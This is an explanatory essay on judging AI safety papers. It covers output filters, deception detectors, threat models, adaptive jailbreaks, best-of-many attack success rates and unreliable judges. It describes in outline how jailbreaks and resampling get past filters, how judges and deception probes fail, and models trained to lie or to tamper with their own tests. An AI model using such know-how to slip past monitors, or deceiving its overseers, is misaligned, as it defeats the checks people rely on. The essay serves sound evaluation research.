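# Reporting limits, failed attacks and negative results in AI safety papers

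## What a safety paper reports and the terms used to judge it

A safety mechanism is a technique for preventing or detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system. Researchers who propose one usually publish a paper describing the technique, their tests and their conclusions about how well it works. They tend to make both a method claim, that the test measures what they think it measures, and a mechanism claim, that the technique works under stated conditions. The few terms needed to judge these claims come mostly from computer security.

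Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call a mechanism a defence when it has to withstand an attacker. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines a narrower term, misuse safeguards, as technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. The term covers filters and refusal training but not techniques for catching a model that misleads its own users or developers, and those techniques are harder to test.

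### Three mechanisms

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answer on its way to the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After every token, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The system can't take back text the user has already seen, so the classifier has to learn to judge whole answers from their beginnings. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. A first check that needs little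 computation passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines a deception detector as a method that could predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily needing evidence from its behaviour. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, so an honest mistake does not count. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors. One is a language model that reads the reasoning the tested model writes out before answering, and another is a classifier that uses the probabilities the tested model assigns to words. The other two are probes, small classifiers that use activations, the numbers inside the network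 as it computes.

Testing any of these requires examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest. An expert can usually tell from a text whether it contains dangerous instructions, but whether a model lied depends on what it believed. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be carrying out a trained reflex without trying to influence what Alice believes. Similarly, a model told to play a liar may only be following directions.

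Training a model to refuse changes the model itself, whereas a filter or detector runs alongside it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to decline, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This approach was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little, so the model can still do well by giving a partial answer or a refusal with alternatives. Yuan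 and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training and found the newer method safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

### Threat model, attacks, judge, success rate

A test of a defence should start with a threat model: a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that grew out of work on image classifiers, gives the standard argument for writing the threat model down: without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack that beats a defence by going outside its threat model may reveal something useful,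 but it does not refute the claim of robustness.

The threat model for the Anthropic filter determined which attacks counted as successful. Sharma and colleagues worried about non-experts who would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question on the way to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They therefore set out to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Some testers did extract harmful information, but a single harmful answer did not count as a success by that standard.

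The attacks come next, and in this case people carried them out. The company invited 405 participants, offered up to $15,000 and set ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the system they attacked was an early prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. The low refusal figure of 0.38 points comes from a later filter, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks, so the two results describe different systems.

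The judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each attack worked. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a marking scheme for each question, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A much cruder rule counts an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a stock refusal phrase. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small models and compared judges. Attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under the crude rule and 2.7% under a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The crude rule was plainly wrong about those 31, but the researchers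 had no independent labels from which to calculate either judge's error rate.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successes. The "or" matters. For $n$ goals and up to $K$ responses per goal, Nguyen and colleagues write a common version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

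where $q_i$ is the goal, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. One success in $K$ tries is enough for the goal to count. If each try has an independent 1% chance, a single try gives a rate of 1% and 90 tries give about 60%, with no improvement in the attack. Something similar happened when the authors sent a model called Llama 2 fifty harmful requests with no attack applied. With one response per request, all three judges recorded zero successes. With 100 responses per request, the stricter model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and the refusal-phrase rule found one for every request.

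The reported rate is also only an estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the estimand, the quantity it is supposed to estimate. In that paper, the estimand is the probability that an attack of the kind the threat model describes would succeed by the true criterion, which the judge only approximates.

Many detector papers give no attack success rate. They report accuracy on labelled examples, often as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Cooney and colleagues state that attacks on the detector itself were outside the scope of their study. A high AUROC on ordinary examples gives no grounds for calling a detector robust to an adversary.

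### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can see

A static attack comes from a fixed collection, typically prompts that worked on some earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and there is a good chance they will work badly on a new one for incidental reasons. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for language models. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

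They also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. The Anthropic teams came closer to asking how hard it would be, though both kinds of result are called robustness. Cunningham and colleagues report how often testers found a serious weakness, for example 13 times in 695,000 queries against the older filter and 5 times in 569,000 against a newer one.

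An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge of the design, since someone may understand exactly how a filter works and still see only the text that comes out. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access to the model's internals (white-box), access to its outputs along with the scores it gives to possible words, and access to the generated text alone (the last two are both called black-box). A defence that survives attackers with full access should survive those who see less, but one that survives attackers with limited access may still fail against those with more. It is also unsafe to assume that attackers don't know the design. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the method is public and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key.

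The same levels of access apply to evaluators. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides them more finely, starting with outputs only, then adding word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time. In its lie-detection experiments on four large models, access to the first hidden layer made the crucial difference and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training.

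### Two meanings of "negative robustness result"

The phrase can stand for two findings that point in opposite directions.

One is a robustness failure, in which the mechanism breaks under an attack or some other condition. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes probes that score above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but become fragile when the test material differs from the training material. Cooney and colleagues measured their probes and probability-based classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. The median fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance.

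Whether this counts as a failure depends on the labels. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that doesn't flag such a model may be right. Cooney's team therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more reliable, but it gives an advantage to a detector that reads the reasoning.

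The other finding is a failed attack, in which someone tried to beat the mechanism and did not. The defence may be strong, or the attack may have been weak, badly aimed or wrongly run. Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how people apply them. In this respect a failed attack is a null result, meaning a study that did not detect the effect it looked for, which does not prove that the effect is absent. Carlini and colleagues also call robustness a "negative goal", because an attacker needs only one attack that works and so a defender has to show that none does.

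Cunningham and colleagues report an example of each possibility. More than 1,700 hours of testing against their final system produced no attack that drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The paid participants had also found no such attack against an intermediate version, but they had missed a real weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

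### An imaginary detector paper

Suppose researchers build a deception detector and attack it 200 times without success. In the abstract, they write that the detector "is robust" and cite the result of 0 in 200 as evidence. The abstract may be entirely honest and still leave many questions unanswered. Some of the questions below come from Carlini and colleagues' checklist for defences.

- Robust against whom? What did the attackers know about the detector, could they see its scores or the model's internals, and how much time and computing power did they have?
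- Were these 200 different attacks, or one idea in 200 wordings? Did they pursue 200 goals, or make repeated tries at a few?
- Did anyone design the attacks against this detector, or did the authors take them from earlier work? Had the detector met similar ones in training?
- Would the same attacks have beaten a detector with a known weakness? (Such a case is a positive control, a check that the test can find weaknesses at all.)
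- Who or what judged that an attack had failed, and did anybody check those verdicts by hand? In how many of the 200 runs did the model actually deceive?
- How often does the detector raise an alarm over an honest answer?
- How high could the true success rate be if 200 attempts produced no success?
- Which models, languages and kinds of deception did the authors cover, and do they give these as boundary conditions, the limits within which they showed the result to hold?
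- Is "robust" a claim about the detector, or a description of how this one test came out?
- Did the authors try other attacks that they left out, and would they have submitted the paper if 20 of the 200 had worked?

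## Claims about a measurement method and claims about a safety mechanism

The researchers in the imaginary paper wrote that their detector "is robust" because none of 200 attacks succeeded. This is a claim about the mechanism, that the detector withstands the kind of attacker they had in mind. The failed attacks are evidence for it only if the reader first accepts a claim about the method, that the attacks and the judge would probably have exposed a weakness if the detector had one.

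The two claims need different evidence. To support the method claim, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with human readers' verdicts, check that the test requests are harmful, and try the test on a mechanism they already know to be weak. They could do most of this before anyone builds the new detector, and they would learn nothing from it about how well the detector works.

### Four combinations

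A test may be valid or invalid for a given threat model, and the mechanism may be robust or fragile under it.

| | Robust mechanism | Fragile mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Valid test | The paper may conclude that the mechanism withstood these attacks under the stated conditions. | The paper may conclude that the mechanism breaks under the stated conditions. |
| Invalid test | The paper may conclude nothing about the mechanism. A low attack success rate would be right by luck, and a high one would be a false alarm. | The paper may conclude nothing about the mechanism. A low attack success rate would be false reassurance, and a high one would be right by luck. |

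Researchers are trying to find out which column they are in. They first need to determine which row they are in, and they can learn a good deal about that.

A paper can be complete even if the mechanism it tests fails, as long as the test is valid. Suppose a team designs a filter, tests it soundly and finds that it fails against patient attackers. Developers then know not to rely on it against such attackers, and other teams can use the test on the next filter. The finding is also more certain than a positive one would have been, because a single confirmed break within the threat model is enough to show that the filter fails. Nasr's team broke most of the 12 published defences they tried, which refuted the robustness claims for those they broke and strengthened the case for testing with adaptive attacks.

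An invalid test can't support a claim that a safety mechanism works or a claim that it fails. For example, a judge that misses harmful answers will make any filter look strong, and the 96.0% success rate that Nguyen's team recorded under the refusal-phrase rule doesn't show that the models were fragile. Discarding that figure doesn't show that they were robust either, because the same judge could have produced it for models that really were fragile.

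A badly designed test can still find a real failure in a safety filter. Suppose such a test gives a success rate of 40%, and an expert reads one of the flagged answers and confirms that it contains what the filter was supposed to stop. The 40% is still worthless, but the answer proves that the filter can fail, because the expert checked it without relying on the test. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work of this kind from their criticism of attack success rates. They point out that much red teaming (deliberately trying to draw bad behaviour out of a system) aims to produce examples and uncover unexpected problems, not to measure anything.

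### From a number to a claim

Most papers do report a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues work out what must be true for it to support a comparison. In their made-up example, a team tries a new jailbreak and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The descriptive claim that the new jailbreak scored higher in this run is beyond dispute. The team makes an inferential claim if it generalises the result to other requests and attempts of the same kind, and an evaluative claim if it calls the new jailbreak superior.

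A clinical trial has the same structure. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. A significance test helps us generalise from these patients to future ones, but it doesn't help us decide whether the treatment is better overall, which also depends on side effects and perhaps on cost and access. In a paper on a defence, it is easy to move between the three kinds of claim without noticing. "Three of our 500 attacks got through" is descriptive, "fewer than 2% of such attacks would get through" is inferential, and "the filter makes the model safe to release" is evaluative. A reader can accept the descriptive claim and still have good reason to reject the evaluative one.

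To say precisely what an inferential claim is about, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking as three things, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ gives the true answer to whether a response is the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. One can picture it as an expert who applies the developer's policy without error. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each has. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

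$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R_P, P) = 1\right]$$

where $P$ is a harmful request and $R_P$ is the response the attacker gets when pursuing it under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$.

Researchers usually can't observe $s$ or all of $\mathcal{D}$, so they replace the criterion with a judge $J$ and the distribution with a finite list of requests, and then count successes. If the judge is biased or the list is unrepresentative, running more attacks will only give a more precise estimate of something other than $\alpha$.

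The criterion itself can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, and the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Many jailbreak papers use refusal as their criterion, which is far more sensible but still questionable. For example, OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards safe partial answers, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count many of those as successful attacks.

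Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to estimate (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates are valid measurements of those quantities (measurement validity).

### One attempt against the best of 392

One published comparison of two attacks is not coherent, however well its judge works. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, GCG, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, GCG got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova's team found that this selection step made only a modest difference, so the 0.89 is roughly the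 share of goals for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded.

If every response to a goal has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{392}.$$

An attack that succeeded on each goal only about once in 180 responses would score 0.89 under one rule, while an attack that works nearly a third of the time scores 0.31 under the other.

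The 0.31 can't be converted into a best-of-392 rate for a second comparison, because it is based on only one response per goal. The best-of-392 rate would also be 0.31 if the same 31% of goals succeeded on every attempt and the rest never did, but it would be practically 1 if every goal had a 31% chance on each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the researchers could have made a fairer comparison by taking the best of 392 of the 500 candidate attacks that GCG had produced for each goal along the way.

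They also ran an experiment to find out where the high score came from. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, using Llama 2 models of two sizes. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest levels of randomness in the model's word choice, but the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. Under the more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but many requests with a small chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

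Chu and colleagues' large comparison of 17 jailbreaks may have the same problem. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but tried the unmodified requests only once. When Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fifty times each, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to think that most of those jailbreaks work better than repeating the unmodified request.

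Counting the best of many attempts suits a threat model in which attackers can retry freely and recognise a good answer when they get one. Counting a single attempt suits one in which the developer bans users after the first suspicious request. Researchers have to choose between these methods before comparing anything, and make their choice clear to readers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the calculation was often missing from the published code. Researchers usually can't fix these problems afterwards unless they kept detailed records.

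### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Even when two papers count attempts in the same way, their success rates can still be invalid. One reason is that the requests may not violate the policy being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu's team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova's team judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. Chu's team had reported success rates above 0.80 in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy, but the models may have been answering acceptable questions.

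The judge introduces error in a way that researchers can write down. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate (the share of harmful responses it flags, also called recall) and FPR its false positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). With single attempts, the expected attack success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which $\alpha$ is 0.5 for two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Another team saw something similar in practice when their judges frequently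 mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful, a mistake they rarely saw with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human readers in this setting. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and ran five kinds of attack on four models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and paid a labelling company to have the other 4,272 rated. They reviewed 90 of the company's assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

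They then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Many of the judges' scores were close to that. On requests sent without any adversarial rewording, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing its threshold wouldn't have made it reliable. A vote among the judges wouldn't have helped much either, because on several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong.

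The researchers chose the 6,642 responses by running a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, over everything and having people rate only what it flagged as harmful. Most attacks fail, and paying people to read thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. But no human saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't measure how much harm judges miss. The selection also removed most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, so a judge that scores near 50% on this material might do far better on everything the models wrote. The hard cases still matter a great deal for a best-of-many success rate, because one false alarm is enough to turn a failure into a success.

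The 17 March 2026 version of *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 6,642 labels in its abstract but 6,442 in its introduction. The two batches add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be swapped, because the paper reports that responses become rarer as the harm rating rises. If the counts are right, human readers agreed with StrongREJECT on only 22% of the responses it had flagged.

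The researchers correct reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In the case they present first, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest rate of any attack before correction and the lowest after it. For single attempts, however, the correction removes false alarms without adding back the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision times the flagged share equals $\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha$, which is lower than the true rate $\alpha$ whenever the judge misses any harmful responses. In the example above, the judge flags 60% of the second system's responses and 75% of those are truly harmful, so the corrected rate is 45%, while the true rate is 50%.

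Another proposed remedy is ReliableBench, the 41 HarmBench requests on which the judges did best. The judges average 70% accuracy on these, against 57% or 53% on all 100 (the text gives both figures). Some of that gain comes from choosing the requests by the judges' accuracy. Dropping requests that are hard to judge also changes the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A success rate on the remaining 41 may be more trustworthy, but it doesn't cover the harms that are hardest to recognise.

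Other papers measure how often judges miss harmful responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human readers on 596 responses and found that recall, the share of harmful responses a judge catches, ranged from 0.06 to 0.974. If those figures held for a defence that failed every time, the measured attack success rate would be 6% with one judge and 97% with another. The paper is a preprint by one researcher at a company, so the exact numbers call for some caution. But *Know Thy Judge* (2025) also found serious misses. Small changes that did not affect a response's safety raised a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful responses it misses) by as much as 0.24. If the true attack success rate were 50%, that rise would lower the measured rate by 12 percentage points without any improvement in the defence.

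*Judge Reliability Harness* describes software for finding such problems before an evaluation starts. The software checks whether a judge's scores stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning of a response, and whether they change when the meaning changes. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting or length alone could cause errors.

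### A detector without trusted examples

All of these studies of judges assume that a person can read a response and tell whether it is harmful. A comparable assumption may not hold for deception detectors. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

Smith and colleagues place apparent reflexes, like that of the model trained to give Alice wrong answers, on a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith's team wants a detector to catch only this last kind of deception, and a single observation may not be enough to tell it from a conditioned response. A dog that whines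 at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. An observer would have to vary the situation to find out, for example by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can do the same with language models by varying the prompt, but it takes careful work for each behaviour.

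Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as it did so. Under MASK's rules this answer is dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction. When they asked several models whether prompts like these were plausible in real use, all but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. They acknowledge that this question was leading, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. For MASK, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

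A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith's team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this under questioning and was very hard to talk out of it. With the MASK characters, though, a single message telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes.

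A detector's accuracy figure measures its agreement with the labels. If it agrees with 95% of the labels and a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, its true accuracy could be as low as $95\% - e$, which is 75% when 20% of the labels are wrong. If $e$ is unknown, the 95% gives no useful guarantee. On a dataset of role-played lies, a detector that reacted to role-play could score very well, while one that responded only to real deception would appear to fail. The score alone therefore doesn't prove that a detector is good or bad.

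Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem and find none of them sufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are much easier to produce, and a model can make them without trying to mislead anyone. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.

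Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is generally clear, and Smith's team considers this approach sound for current models. But it labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A detector might then succeed only by picking up words about deceiving, and fail on a later model that doesn't write down its plan.

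Smith and colleagues initially thought it promising to train a known belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat it as fact. But researchers then have to check whether the model really holds the belief, using much the same methods as for any other model. Earlier work had found that such training doesn't always work, especially when the belief is implausible. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they lose some of the behaviour that would have confirmed it. The 13 models that Cooney's team built avoid this problem only where the hidden belief appears in the written reasoning.

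Studying models that carry out tasks in realistic settings has a different advantage, because their actions can contradict their words. But each action also has more possible explanations, and Smith's team thinks current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody can check without real examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need good evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

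They don't consider the problem hopeless. They recommend ruling out role-play when designing tests and studying how a model's beliefs persist across contexts. They also see value in a narrower target, such as catching models that tamper with the tests of their own code, which researchers can check by looking at what the model did. A detector validated this way would support a claim about tampering, but a claim about strategic deception would need separate evidence.

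### Do the two claims really come apart?

A critic could object that these two kinds of claim are hard to separate. Researchers trust a test because it gives the right answer on mechanisms whose robustness they already know. Broken defences are easy to find, but nobody has a supply of defences known to be robust against every attacker in a realistic threat model, since that is what the test is meant to establish. Researchers would therefore have to calibrate the test on mechanisms whose robustness is still in question.

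A test that worked on older safety mechanisms can also fail on a new one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't cover defences, but it names Circuit Breakers as one that is likely to make judges less reliable. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content, and a judge that has only seen ordinary answers and refusals may misclassify this text. Researchers therefore can't fully settle a claim about the measurement method before they look at the mechanism being tested.

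The objection is right about this, but it doesn't make the reasoning circular. To calibrate a judge, researchers need to know whether particular responses are harmful. They don't need to know whether the defence is robust. An expert can read 200 responses from a new filter and label each one while having no idea whether a better attack would get through. With such labels, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates on that filter and rearrange the earlier formula for single attempts:

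$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and jailbreak wherever it may differ, and correcting statistically for the differences where they are large.

The better a defence looks, the more work it takes to confirm that the result isn't due to the judge missing harmful responses. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 10,000 responses, all correctly, and 1 in 1,000 of the rest is also harmful. Then the judge has missed about 10, and the true attack success rate is double the reported one. An expert would have to read about 1,000 unflagged responses to find a single miss.

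The objection is much stronger for deception detectors. To label a response as deceptive, researchers have to decide what the model believed, and if they used a detector to decide that, they would be testing the detector against itself. They need other evidence, such as actions that contradict the model's words, and Smith and colleagues show that this evidence is hard to get.

Labelling responses does not solve the separate problem of whether the attacks were strong enough. A positive control can show that a set of attacks finds a known weakness, but not that the same attacks would find whatever weakness the new mechanism has. A claim of robustness therefore always depends on a judgement about how good the attacks were, while a confirmed break within the threat model does not.

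## What a failed attack shows about robustness

An attack can fail because the mechanism is robust or because the attack was too weak, and both cases look the same in a table of results. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how likely the attack was to succeed against a vulnerable mechanism.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this. Let $r$ be the probability, before anyone attacks, that the mechanism is robust, and let $w$ be the probability that the attack finds a weakness if one exists. A robust mechanism survives for certain, and a weak one survives with probability $1 - w$. After a failed attack, the probability that the mechanism is robust is therefore

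$$\frac{r}{r + (1 - r)(1 - w)}.$$

Later attacks have broken many published defences, so $r = 0.2$ is not too pessimistic. With this value, if the attack had a 30% chance of finding a weakness, its failure raises the probability of robustness from 20% to only 26%. If it had a 95% chance, its failure raises the probability to 83%. The table gives results for other values.

| Probability of robustness before the attack | After a failure, $w = 0.3$ | After a failure, $w = 0.6$ | After a failure, $w = 0.95$ |
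|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 12% | 51% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 83% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 95% |

Readers can reasonably disagree about $r$, but researchers can estimate $w$ by running the same attack on a mechanism with a known weakness, as a positive control. Otherwise, each reader has to guess how good the attack was.

Several failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than one, provided they are independent. Nine independent failed attacks with $w = 0.3$ would give slightly stronger evidence than a single failed attack with $w = 0.95$. But attacks that share an idea tend to miss the same weaknesses, and Carlini and colleagues warn that applying many nearly identical attacks is not useful.

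The formula treats a robust mechanism as one that never fails. Realistically, the choice is often between an acceptable and an unacceptable level of risk, and an attack may sometimes succeed even when the risk is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, allows for this with two probabilities: $q_1$, the chance that a test draws harm from an unsafe system, and $q_0$, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

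$$\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}.$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$, a failure cuts those odds to a ninth when $q_0 = 0.1$, but only to two thirds when $q_0 = 0.85$, because the attack then succeeds against almost every system and its failure may just be bad luck. (With $q_0 = 0$, this is the earlier formula written in odds.) These values are illustrative. In practice, $q_0$ is hard to estimate because researchers would need a system they already know to be acceptable.

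### No successes in 200 attempts

The researchers in the imaginary paper attacked their detector 200 times and never succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of 200 failures would be $(1-p)^{200}$, which equals 5% when $p \approx 1.5\%$. If the true rate were any higher, the researchers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ attempts without a success.

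A rate of 1.5% sounds low, but it is a rate per attempt. An attacker who made another 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{100} \approx 0.78.$$

So the researchers can't rule out a detector that would probably fail within the next 100 tries.

Tests need many more prompts when failures are rare. Kaur considers two systems, one with half the harm rate of the other, and calculates how many prompts it takes for a test with no failures to raise the odds tenfold that the tested system is the safer one. If the worse system fails 1% of the time, 458 prompts are enough. If it fails 0.01% of the time, the test needs 46,049, far more than any of the eight public test sets in the paper contains.

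Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because one harmful answer also favours the 0.5% rate, since a 1% rate would normally produce about five. The comparison holds only for claims about rates. A single confirmed success still refutes a claim that no such attack can work.

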